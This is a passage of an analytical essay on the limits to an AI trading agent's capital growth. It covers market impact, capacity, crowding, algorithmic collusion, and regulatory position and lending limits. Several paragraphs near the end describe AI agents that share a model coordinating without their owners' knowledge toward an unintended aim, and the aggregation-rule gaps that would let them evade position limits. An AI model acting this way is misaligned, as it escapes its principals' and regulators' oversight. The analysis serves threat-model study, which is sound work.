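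Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. They attribute part of the loss to a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, and part to wrong bets on Asian shares. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes all of it to the hedge fund. Despite the loss, both reports put the firm's trading revenue for the year so far at more than $40 billion, which exceeds its total for 2025.

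Jane Street's loss was almost four times its owners' total equity in 2019. Limits that scale with equity had allowed larger possible losses as the firm's capital grew, and the added capital let it absorb this one. That same month, Situational Awareness had to sell a large part of its portfolio after margin calls. Jane Street also cut its risk, but an internal note quoted by Doherty and colleagues presents this as a choice, made despite a "large year-to-date increase in trading capital".

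Jane Street is much better evidence than Archegos that retained profits can compound for years under equity-proportional limits. But it is a single firm that stands out because it succeeded. Many others have faced similar limits and stayed small or failed, so its growth rate is a poor guide to what a typical trader could expect. India's market regulator also accuses it of manipulating prices there, which it denies. And Jane Street's owners chose to keep the profits in the firm, whereas an AI agent's profits belong to its principal, who may want them paid out.

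Optiver, another large market maker, shows how much that decision matters. It made a net profit of €1.769 billion in 2025, but its equity rose only from €4.905 billion to €5.490 billion, an increase equal to a third of the profit. If the imaginary agent's principal left only a third of each year's profit in the account, the agent would need about 45 years to turn its million into a billion.

If Jane Street's equity kept growing at 51% a year, it would pass $1 trillion in less than eight years, and every ratio that its lenders and rating agencies watch could stay where it is now. But the firm might not find enough profitable trades for that much money.

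## Does the size of the market set a ceiling?

Large orders move prices against whoever places them, so a strategy's return falls as a trader puts more money into it, and beyond some size extra money adds no profit. Most professional traders would therefore reject the assumption that the imaginary agent's strategy, which turned a million dollars into a billion, worked as well with $500 million as with $1 million. The effect of size on returns is the most serious economic objection to the idea that a profitable account can keep growing, and the objection is probably correct for any single strategy.

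### How large orders move prices

A trader who wants $10 million of a company's shares rarely places one order, because only a small amount is on offer at the current price at any moment. She splits the purchase into many small orders over minutes or hours. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder. Her orders tend to push the price up, so the last shares cost her more than the first. This effect on the price is called market impact.

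On average, impact follows a formula known as the square-root law:

impact = Yσ√(Q/V).

Here Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the total daily trading volume, σ is the asset's daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1. For a stock with $1 billion of daily trading and a daily volatility of 2%, a $10 million purchase raises the price by about 0.2%, and a $40 million purchase raises it by about 0.4%. The larger purchase has twice the price impact on four times as many shares, so the total cost of that impact is eight times as high.

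Much of the early evidence came from hedge funds' records of their own trades, which may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, avoided this problem by using eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identified the account behind every order. They estimated the law's exponent 2,299 times, once for each liquid stock in each of two periods. The estimates averaged 0.489. An exact square root would give 0.5, and their simulations suggested that the estimation method accounts for the difference. Separate estimates for 1,293 active traders averaged 0.493.

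Other markets give similar results. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found an exponent of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures metaorders from the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management (CFM). *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple's shares and found that a square root fitted far better than a straight line. This test is weaker, because Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged together and the exponent could lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.66.

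An agent could hardly avoid price impact by hiding how good its forecasts are. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data to produce metaorders that nobody had placed. The square-root law still described their impact, which suggests that prices respond to the volume of trading and not to what the trader knows. Trading more slowly doesn't help much either. According to Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, an order of a given size has about the same impact whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of trading while it lasts. They add that the cause of the law is still in dispute and that the evidence typically covers orders up to about a tenth of daily volume.

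### The best size for a trade

We can use the law to work out how large a trade should be. Suppose the agent has an edge of α on a trade, before the cost of its own orders. Its expected profit on a position of size Q is

profit = αQ − cσQ√(Q/V).

The constant c converts the final price movement into an average cost. Since impact follows a square-root curve during the purchase, the trader pays two-thirds of the final movement on average. Sato and Kanazawa's average value for Y was 0.84, so buying costs about 0.56. If selling costs the same, the total is about 1.1, so c = 1 is a reasonable round figure.

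One more dollar in the position adds α to the expected profit and costs (3/2)cσ√(Q/V). Profit is highest where the two are equal, at

Q* = V(2α/3cσ)².

At that size, impact uses up two-thirds of the edge and the profit is αQ*/3. Hey and colleagues find the same fraction for a lasting edge, using a more detailed model in which impact fades over time. The table uses daily trading of $1 billion, volatility of 2% and an edge of 0.5%.

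| Size of position | Gain before impact | Cost of impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,000 | $600 | $4,400 |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | $138,900 | $92,600 | $46,300 |
| $40 million | $200,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| $62.5 million | $312,500 | $312,500 | $0 |
| $100 million | $500,000 | $632,500 | −$132,500 |

The formula does not include the account's equity. With leverage of 2, an account needs about $14 million to take the best position. The best position for an account with $14 billion is the same, and it makes the same $46,300. So the size of the market does set a ceiling, one that does not rise with profits as a leverage limit does.

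The ceiling rises steeply with skill. Doubling the edge quadruples the most profitable trade size and multiplies the profit by eight. In this market, an edge of 0.1% can earn at most $370 a trade, while an edge of 1% can earn about $370,000. The larger trade would take up 11% of the day's volume, which is around the limit of what researchers have tested. If AI systems become much better forecasters than people, the capacity of human strategies will be a poor guide to that of AI strategies.

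Each market also has its own ceiling. An agent that found a fresh edge of 0.5% every day in each of 100 such markets would make almost $1.2 billion over 250 trading days, on positions totaling $2.8 billion. No ordinary trader finds that many good opportunities, but the example shows that profits limited by market size can still be very large.

Strategies can also stop working for reasons other than the trader's size. Trend-following funds buy what has recently risen and sell what has recently fallen. Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, studied about 100 futures contracts and found that the fastest version of this strategy had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, of 0.84 between 1995 and 2009 but 0.12 afterwards. By their estimate, the impact of the funds' own trades would have lowered the ratio by only about 0.1. They attribute the decline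 to a change in how market makers respond to predictable orders. An agent that wants to keep growing would have to replace strategies that stop working as well as those that can't absorb more money.

### Growth beyond capacity

A strategy's capacity is the amount of capital beyond which its total profit stops rising. Suppose the imaginary agent still earns 50% a year, but only on the first $100 million. The account reaches that sum in 11 to 12 years. If the money above $100 million earns nothing, the account then grows by $50 million a year instead of compounding, and the agent needs about 29 years to reach $1 billion, compared with 17 in the original example.

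But the agent can invest the surplus elsewhere. A broad index of shares or a portfolio of government bonds can absorb far more money than a clever trading strategy. If everything above $100 million returns 5% a year, the account reaches $1 billion in about 25 years. By then the surplus earns $45 million a year, almost as much as the strategy, and the account is compounding again, though more slowly.

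The agent could also add other strategies, but this usually involves a trade-off. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams*, a 2014 paper on combining many trading signals, shows in its appendix that a portfolio's capacity rises as its turnover falls. Strategies that trade rarely can therefore take more capital, but they offer fewer chances to compound. The agent could also put the money into a business outside the markets, as Jane Street did when it put some of its trading profits into AI companies.

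### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies runs the best-known strategy of limited size in its Medallion fund, which trades by algorithm. The fund averaged 66% a year before fees and had no losing year in 31 years, according to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Fees eventually reached 5% of assets and 44% of profits, but Fortune (2024) puts investors' average return after fees at almost 40% a year from 1988 to 2023.

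At 40% a year, $1 million becomes about $180 billion in 36 years. Renaissance never let its Medallion fund compound like this. Simons believed that the algorithms would stop working if the fund became too large, so the firm closed it to new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005. It also paid out profits every year. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts Medallion's trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, mostly for employees, or a little over $3 billion a year. According to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, the fund earned its profits by running dozens of strategies together as one system. Its owners therefore worried about size even with many strategies to spread the money across.

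The firm's other funds suggest that Simons was right. Renaissance managed about $42 billion in total by 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that the finance professor Bradford Cornell examined two of the funds Renaissance sold to outsiders and found their returns "relatively mundane". If the firm had been able to earn Medallion's returns on tens of billions more, it could have charged far higher fees on that money. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the firm may also have kept its best trades for its own staff.

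Medallion is good evidence that a strategy can use only so much capital, but weaker evidence for a limit on wealth. Its profits made its owners rich, including Simons, who was worth an estimated $31.8 billion. If they had left their money in the fund and put the surplus into government bonds, its trading positions might have been no larger, but its equity would have been many times higher. The size of the market explains why they had little use for the surplus in the fund, but they still chose to take it out.

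### Do returns always fall with size?

Finance theorists usually assume that returns fall as a fund grows. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, used this assumption to explain why investors put money into mutual funds with good records, even though those funds do not go on to beat the market. Some managers in their model are skilled, but the larger their fund gets, the harder it is for them to earn an excess return. Investors add money to funds with good results until the expected excess return, after fees, is zero. A skilled manager then has a bigger fund and earns more in fees than an unskilled one, but investors do equally well with either.

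Ignoring fees, investors in Berk and Green's model would keep adding money until the position in our table reached $62.5 million, where the profit is zero. A trader who reinvests her own profits has no reason to go that far. She would stop at $27.8 million and keep a third of the edge. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that the model deals incorrectly with funds that move away from their best size because of their investment returns, which is how the trader's account grows.

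The evidence from mutual funds is less clear than the theory. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compares funds with almost identical records that fall on different sides of a boundary between ratings from the research firm Morningstar. The fund with the better rating attracts more money, so if size hurts performance, it should do worse afterwards. The study found little evidence that it does. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every large investor is near its limit. However, the extra money is small compared with the thousandfold growth in our example, and a fund that trades slowly may still have plenty of room to grow at a size where a fast strategy has none.

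### Could the best forecaster come to own the market?

An old argument in economics holds that traders with poor forecasts lose their money to traders with better ones, until only the better forecasters matter. If so, a sufficiently good AI forecaster might end up with most of the wealth in a market, and only the size of the market would limit its growth.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a simple case in which everyone follows the Kelly rule, betting to maximise long-run growth. They show that the price of a contract paying $1 if an event happens equals the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. After each bet, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability implied by the market price.

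Suppose there are two bettors and the event has a true probability of 0.6. The better forecaster knows this, while her rival always believes 0.5. Whenever the event happens, the ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Otherwise it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 per bet.

If she starts with 1% of the money, the ratio of her money to everyone else's is 1 to 99. If the logarithm of that ratio grows at its average rate of 0.0201 per bet, she has half the money after ln 99/0.0201, or about 228 bets.

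| Her share of the money | Bets needed on average drift | Market price | Her growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.501 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 119 | 0.51 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 228 | 0.55 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 337 | 0.59 | 0.02% |
| 99% | 456 | 0.599 | 0.0002% |

She never borrows, and even at the start she stakes only about a fifth of her wealth on each bet, so a leverage limit would not affect her. Her growth slows as her share rises, because the price moves towards her belief and her rival has hardly any money left to lose.

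Her share after 228 bets also depends on luck. A result one standard deviation below or above the average leaves her with about 5% or 95% of the money instead of 50%. Her share grows more slowly when the rival is less wrong. If the true probability were 0.51 instead of 0.6, she would need about 23,000 bets to get from 1% to half.

Several assumptions make this takeover easier than it would be in a real market. The rival never learns, and nobody adds or withdraws money. Both bettors also ignore their own effect on the price, which is unrealistic for someone who holds half the money. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated more cautious bettors, who bet as if their beliefs lay partway between their own forecast and the market price, wealth stayed more evenly spread. A bettor who fully accepted the market price would not bet, and so would lose nothing. Index investors are similar, since they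 hold the market without betting against anyone's forecast.

Economists have proved more general versions of this result, but these depend on strict conditions. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from a 1992 finding by Blume and Easley that, among traders who save according to the same rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody does this, accurate forecasters may not end up with the most wealth. Sandroni instead lets traders choose how much to save and assumes they are equally patient, meaning they give the same weight to future spending. Accurate forecasters then prosper, and inaccurate ones are eventually driven out of the market.

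Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that this result depends on complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome. In such markets, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. When some outcomes have no contract, the result can fail. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can sell a contract on her own future salary, for example. Even where the theorems apply, they describe what happens eventually, and that could take longer than any principal or agent will be around.

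An AI agent has no household to support. If it could reinvest all its profits, it would have an advantage over human traders who forecast equally well but spend part of theirs. But the agent's principal can withdraw profits to spend, and the account then acts in the market like that of an impatient trader, however patient the agent is.

### Rivals with the same skill

So far the better forecaster has faced weaker rivals, but a capable AI system is more likely to compete with others like it, since several firms can build similar models or buy access to the same one. If ten agents discover the same opportunity, they share its capacity. CFM's *Packed in like sardines* (2019) cites research showing that buying a given number of a company's shares has the same price impact whether one investor buys them all or many investors split the purchase at the same time.

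CFM illustrates the effect with a share that a trader expects to rise by 8 cents. With typical execution and an average amount of similar trading by others, the most she can make is $5,400. On less crowded days the maximum is $16,000, and on more crowded days it is $640. CFM uses its trading methods to sell its funds, so it has an interest in showing that execution matters, but the effect of crowding also follows from the square-root law.

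In our example, a single agent makes $46,300 by trading $27.8 million. If two agents have the same edge and each chooses its best order given what the other does, they trade $40 million in total and make $20,000 each. With ten agents, the total rises to about $57 million and each makes only $1,350. Their combined profit is less than a third of what one agent would have made alone, because each ignores the costs its orders impose on the others.

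Lopez-Lira and Tang found signs of this kind of competition in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). Returns from trading on a language model's reading of news headlines declined as more people adopted such models.

The ten agents could make more by trading less. If each traded only $2.8 million, they would share the full $46,300 and make $4,630 each. But any one of them could then raise its order to $15 million and make $15,000, which would reduce the profit of each of the others to about $2,800. Human traders in this position would need some way to stop each other from cheating, and an explicit agreement might be illegal.

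Trading algorithms may learn to hold back without any agreement to do so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several informed traders used reinforcement learning. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition and earned higher profits as a result, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

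Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, the algorithms learn to treat an unusual price movement as a sign that someone has traded too much, and respond by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of losing future profits keeps them all cautious. This works only when many investors ignore information and there is little random trading to obscure the signal. In the second, an algorithm tries a large trade, loses money through bad luck, and stops making large trades before it can learn that they are profitable on average. If all the algorithms make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

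Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word makes no sense where there is no agreement or intent. The distinction matters for the law, but much less for how fast an agent's account can grow, since the extra profits are the same whatever we call the behavior.

A more important doubt is how often algorithms would reach this outcome outside a simple simulation. Research on product pricing gives mixed results. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that two competing algorithms could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 rounds, but they learned punishments strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. Financial markets have more participants, and a new firm can enter with an algorithm that has not learned to hold back. I therefore expect competition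 to limit most agents' profits more than collusion protects them, although a market with few capable agents could be an exception.

The same possibility complicates the idea that competition keeps each agent small. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents with the same underlying model may make the same errors, whereas the usual argument for efficient markets assumes that errors are independent. Such agents might also share an aim that none of their principals intended. Each principal would then see only one modest account, but the capital available for that aim would be the total across all the agents' accounts.

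## Which outside limits do not grow with the account?

Regulators, exchanges, lenders and bookmakers also set limits that do not depend on how much money a trader has. A speculator in corn futures, for example, may hold no more contracts with $100 billion than with $100 million. Unlike a leverage limit, an absolute limit could stop an account from growing beyond a certain size. Whether it does depends on what it restricts, and on how easily a trader whose account is growing can get the limit raised or move her money elsewhere.

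### Futures

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. US federal rules limit how many contracts a speculator may hold in 25 physical commodities, and CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* lists the current limits. The limits are strictest in the spot month, the last period before delivery. A trader with too many contracts then could demand more of the commodity than anyone can deliver, and the other side would have to pay almost any price to get out of their contracts.

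The CFTC sets each spot-month limit at or below 25% of the estimated supply available for delivery. The limit is 1,200 contracts for corn and 6,000 for gold. For crude oil, it is 6,000 contracts three business days before trading ends, then falls to 5,000 and then 4,000.

Outside the spot month, federal limits cover only nine agricultural contracts. The usual formula is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) plus 2.5% of the rest. Corn's limit of 57,800 contracts therefore corresponds to open interest of about 2.16 million:

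0.10 × 50,000 + 0.025 × 2,112,000 = 57,800.

A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so at $4 a bushel the largest permitted position is worth about $1.16 billion. If the broker requires 5% margin, an account needs $58 million of equity to hold it. The margin requirement limits accounts with less than that, but once an account reaches $58 million, more equity doesn't allow the trader to hold any more corn futures.

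Regulators raise these limits because the market has grown, regardless of how much any one trader's account has grown. CME Group's *New Single- and All-Month Position Limits in CBOT Grain and Oilseed Products* gives the corn limit from January 2012 as 33,000 contracts. The present limit, from the CFTC's 2020 rules, is 75% higher. An account growing at 50% a year would grow that much in less than 17 months.

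Exemptions allow some traders to hold more. The main one is for hedging, such as when a grain company sells futures to protect itself against a fall in the value of the grain it holds. This is little use to an agent that wants to bet on the price, because a hedge has to offset a risk the business already has. An exemption for natural gas is more useful to such an agent. The basic spot-month limit is 2,000 contracts, but a trader who holds none that require physical delivery may hold up to 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange that lists them, plus another 10,000 in equivalent swaps. With two exchanges, the total is 30,000.

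For metals, energy and the other farm products, the exchanges decide what applies outside the spot month, and they often use accountability levels instead of limits. A trader may exceed an accountability level without breaking any rule. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) explains that the exchange may then order her to stop adding to the position or to reduce it. The exchange may also ask about her strategy.

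The accountability levels for crude oil are 10,000 contracts in a single month and 20,000 across all months, according to CME Group's *Position Limits, Accountability Levels and Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024). Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so 20,000 contracts are worth $1.4 billion at $70 a barrel. The exchange's staff decide whether a trader has to stop at these levels.

Money can help a trader get an exemption from a hard limit. CME Group may consider her financial status when she applies, along with whether she could build up and sell the position in an orderly way. Federal guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also lets exchanges base some of their own limits on the average share of the market that speculators held over the previous year, so these limits can rise if speculators come to hold a larger share.

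### Options

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, usually 100 shares per contract. Exchanges limit how many contracts a trader may hold on the same side of the market, meaning those that gain when the share price moves in the same direction. For the largest and most heavily traded shares and funds, the usual limit is 250,000 contracts, according to an exchange's filing with the SEC. The limits are meant to prevent manipulation and disruption in the underlying shares, according to another filing published by the SEC.

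Options on the iShares Bitcoin Trust, a listed fund that holds bitcoin, show that an absolute limit can grow faster than a very successful trader's account. Trading in them began in November 2024 with a limit of 25,000 contracts. The SEC approved an increase to 250,000 in July 2025, and Cboe's *Position and Exercise Limit Increases for Options on iShares Bitcoin Trust (IBIT)* (2026) confirms that the limit is now 1,000,000. The limit rose fortyfold in about a year and a half, while an account growing at 50% a year would need about nine years to do the same. This case is unusual because the product was new and its starting limit was therefore cautious.

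One million contracts cover 100 million shares, worth $5 billion at $50 each. The limit also applies only to the options, so a trader who reaches it can still buy shares in the fund or bitcoin itself.

### Margin that rises with the position

Some lenders lend a smaller share of a position's value as the position gets bigger, rather than setting a fixed leverage ratio or a fixed maximum position. Crypto derivatives exchanges such as Binance publish tables of these limits for each contract and revise them often. The highest leverage they advertise is available only for small positions.

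As a simplified example, suppose an exchange's margin requirement, as a share of the position, equals the position's size divided by $200 million. A position of $10 million then needs 5% margin, or $500,000, and a position of $100 million needs 50%, or $50 million. In general,

equity needed = position² / $200 million,

so the largest permitted position grows with the square root of equity. An account needs a hundred times the equity to hold ten times the position.

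This slows the growth of positions far more than an ordinary leverage limit does, but only until the requirement reaches 100% at $200 million. The trader is then paying for the whole position with her own money, and a lender can't ask for more than that on a simple purchase. To restrict her further, the exchange also needs to set a maximum position.

Prime brokers, the parts of banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, do something similar through concentration charges. A broker might ask for 25% margin on a holding it could sell in a day and 60% on one that would take two weeks, since the price may fall a long way before it finishes selling. The charge depends on the holding's size relative to trading in that share, so a trader can avoid it by spreading her money across more companies, which also makes her account safer. She could also split one holding among several prime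 brokers, each of which might see only its own part. A broker that asks about her other positions can allow for them if she answers honestly, but Archegos misled its brokers when they asked.

### Order limits at brokers

Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, brokers that give customers direct access to American stock exchanges must check orders before they go through and block any that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) applies these thresholds to each customer's orders in total and, where appropriate, to particular sectors or securities.

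The rule contains no dollar figure. A broker chooses the thresholds and must be able to justify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends a process for requesting and approving temporary increases, recording the reasons, and later returning the thresholds to their original values. The failings FINRA has found include thresholds set too high for a firm's business and temporary increases that were never reversed.

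Suppose a client whose daily limit is $100 million has doubled her capital and asks for $200 million. Her broker will probably look at her finances and her record, both of which have improved. The daily limit is already set when an order arrives, but over several years it can rise with her equity almost as a leverage limit does. If the broker refuses, she can open an account with another broker, because each one sets limits only for the orders that pass through it.

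The SEC's market access rule aims to limit the broker's own financial exposure, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It is best suited to software that fails quickly. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight under the rule for inadequate controls. A profitable agent that increases its trading gradually, with its broker's approval, does not pose this problem.

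### Bank lending to one borrower

The largest American bank groups must keep their net credit exposure to any one counterparty to no more than 25% of their tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* has the current text. For a bank with $200 billion of tier 1 capital, the limit is $50 billion. For exposures between the very largest institutions, the limit is 15%.

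This limit is proportional to the lender's capital, so a borrower's profits do not raise it. The Federal Register's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018) explains that the limit is meant to contain the damage that one firm's failure could do to the bank. A borrower who reaches it can go to a second bank. Ten banks of this size could lend her $500 billion in total without any of them breaking the rule.

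Collateral makes the limit looser still. Suppose a trader owns $200 billion of listed shares and has borrowed $100 billion from one bank, twice the bank's limit. The bank may subtract eligible collateral from its exposure, including publicly traded shares on which it has first claim, after reducing their value to allow for price falls. With a reduction of 25%, her shares count as $150 billion, which is more than the loan, so the bank's net exposure to her is zero. The amount of collateral she can provide then limits the loan, and that amount grows with her equity.

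The limit is also large compared with the losses that real traders have caused. Archegos cost its banks about $10 billion in total, which is 25% of the capital of a single bank that has $40 billion in capital.

### Limits on winners

Brokers have little reason to restrict customers for making money, but a bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets and loses what they win. Many bookmakers therefore cut the maximum stake, sometimes to a few dollars, for customers who win regularly or whose bets look well informed. This is the only limit here that normally tightens as a customer succeeds.

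If a bookmaker limits a bettor to $20 a bet, and she has an edge of 5% and places 5,000 bets a year, she can expect to make $5,000 a year, whether she has $10,000 or $10 million in the bank. She can try other bookmakers, but they may soon restrict her as well. She can also move to a betting exchange, where customers bet against each other and the operator takes a commission. The operator doesn't lose when she wins, although Betfair, the largest such exchange, has long charged its most profitable customers extra.

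Financial dealers who trade against their own clients have the same incentive. They may offer worse prices to clients who are usually right, or stop dealing with them. An agent that trades on a public exchange is harder to exclude this way, because the other side usually doesn't know who it is.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, usually work like exchanges, but some also limit positions. PredictIt, a small American market run for research, for years capped each trader's stake in a contract at $850. A filing by CME Group (2025) describes event contracts worth up to $1 each, with an accountability level of 250,000 contracts, or at most $250,000.

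Suppose such a contract costs 50 cents and an agent correctly puts the probability at 60%. If it stays at the accountability level, it pays $125,000 and can expect a profit of $25,000. A hundred such trades a year would bring in $2.5 million, however rich the agent already was. A firm limit of this kind would have stopped the better forecaster in the last section's example from gradually winning most of the money in the market. But each contract has its own level, so her total profit would still rise with the number of contracts on offer.

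### Reports and merger notices

Some rules that take effect when a trader reaches a certain size only require reporting. Futures exchanges set reportable levels, above which the firm that handles a trader's account must report her positions every day. For the weekly crude oil options in CME Group's 2024 notice, the reportable level is 25 contracts, while the accountability level, at which the exchange may consider restricting the trader, is 10,000 contracts in a single month.

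The SEC has similar rules for shares. Anyone who trades 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day generally has to register as a large trader. Managers with discretion over at least $100 million of listed American shares must report their holdings every quarter, and an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Archegos avoided the 5% disclosure rule by holding swaps instead of shares.

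Under US merger notification rules, a buyer of a large enough stake in a company must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days, during which they can investigate and decide whether to sue. The basic threshold was $126.4 million in 2025 and changes every year. Investors who buy no more than 10% of a company's voting shares and don't intend to influence it are exempt.

These rules restrict growth by acquisition but not growth by profit. American banking law makes the same distinction even more clearly. A bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if the two would together hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but it may exceed 10% by attracting its own customers.

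### Tax

Tax slows an account's growth but doesn't cap its size. If an account earns a yearly return R and pays a share t of its profit in tax, it grows at R(1 − t). At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a return of 50% becomes 39.5%. A thousandfold increase then takes nearly 21 years instead of 17.

The delay is shorter if the owner can put off paying tax. Shareholders generally owe tax on a gain only when they sell. If the account could postpone all its tax to the end, it would need about 17.5 years. An agent that trades every day cannot do this, so tax costs a fast strategy more than a slow one with the same return.

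A tax on wealth works in much the same way. If the government took 2% of the account every year, a return of 50% would become 47%, and the thousandfold increase would take about 18 years. A tax at a constant rate stops growth only if it takes the whole return, and it would then stop the growth of any account with the same return, whatever its size.

### When many accounts count as one

A trader could avoid a position limit by opening a second account if each account were counted separately, so federal futures rules add accounts together. eCFR's *Limits on Positions* requires a person to count every account whose trading she controls, directly or indirectly, and every account in which she owns 10% or more. The rules also treat people who act under an agreement, even an implied one, as one person.

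A firm that gives a hundred AI agents an account each therefore has a single corn limit for all of them. The same is generally true if it places the accounts in subsidiaries. The firm can apply to have a subsidiary counted separately, but the firm and the subsidiary must not know each other's trading decisions, and they must have "separately developed and independent trading systems". They also need security arrangements, including separate locations, and may not share the employees who control trading. Two subsidiaries whose agents ran on the same underlying model would probably struggle to meet these conditions, although the rules do not mention AI models.

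A hundred unrelated firms that all use the same model are a harder case. They have no common owner, and each controls its own account, so each has its own limit. In a market with open interest of 2.16 million contracts, just 38 accounts at the full corn limit could hold every contract. The company that supplied the model might count as indirectly controlling the trading, but this is unclear under the rules.

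The agents might also coordinate without their owners' knowledge. The rule on agreements applies to persons, which in US commodities law means individuals, companies and similar bodies, not software. Two firms probably have no implied agreement when neither knows what its agent is doing.

Another part of the rules requires anyone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add them together. It does not apply to strangers who use similar software. The CFTC's staff have also suspended most of its effect. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that they will not recommend enforcement unless someone is willfully circumventing the limits. The relief lasts until a new rule on the subject takes effect.

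Lending rules have the same gap. The eCFR's bank exposure rules count a company together with its affiliates, and a person together with their immediate family once the exposure exceeds 5% of the bank's tier 1 capital, but they count unrelated companies whose agents share an aim as separate borrowers. To treat such agents as one trader, an authority would have to know which model runs each account and have evidence that the agents act together. Records of account ownership and control would not be enough.

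### Do the limits add up to a ceiling?

| Limit | What it is proportional to | What it restricts | What a growing trader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal futures limit | Deliverable supply or open interest | Position in one commodity | Trade other commodities |
| Exchange accountability level | A number the exchange chooses | Position, if the exchange objects | Explain the position and hope to keep it |
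| Options limit | A number the exchange sets and the SEC approves | Options on one share or fund | Buy the shares |
| Margin that rises with size | Size of the position, or how long it takes to sell | Borrowing against one position | Spread the money, or borrow less |
| Rule 15c3-5 threshold | The broker's judgment | Orders through one broker | Ask for an increase, or add a broker |
| Bank exposure limit | The bank's capital | Net credit from one bank | Provide collateral, or add a bank |
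| Bookmaker's stake limit | The customer's apparent skill | Stake on each bet | Move to a betting exchange |
| Prediction market limit | A fixed amount | Position in one contract | Trade more contracts |
| Reports and merger notices | Size of trades or holdings | Nothing by itself, though authorities may challenge a merger | File the forms |
| Tax | Usually profit | Growth rate | Delay selling |

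Each of these limits applies to only one market or one lender, or does not specify an amount. A trader who reached all the position limits at once could still put her profits elsewhere, much like a trader whose strategies had no more capacity.

Elsewhere, the law leaves large accounts plenty of room to grow. American law sets no general maximum on how much money a person or company may keep in a bank or how much land they may own. The US Treasury awards no bidder more than 35% of a bond issue at auction, but an investor can buy more from other holders the next day. If all listed American companies were worth $60 trillion, an investor could own 4.9% of every one of them, or about $2.9 trillion. Each stake would be below the 5% disclosure threshold, and she would not need to file merger notices either, as long as she did not intend to influence the companies.

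The limits matter for an agent that is skilled in only a few small markets. The federal limit on oats is 2,000 contracts, so an agent that can predict only the price of oats will not get rich enough to be a concern. The limits matter much less for an agent that can move between markets, particularly if its early profits can pay for the move.

Authorities have occasionally limited the size of a whole firm. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the total assets it had held at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. This absolute limit covered every market the bank operated in and lasted until June 2025. But the Federal Reserve imposed it on a single bank that it already supervised, in response to known misconduct. It also capped only the bank's assets, and Wells Fargo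 continued to earn profits and pay them out to shareholders.

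## Can the owner of the money hold the agent's capital down?

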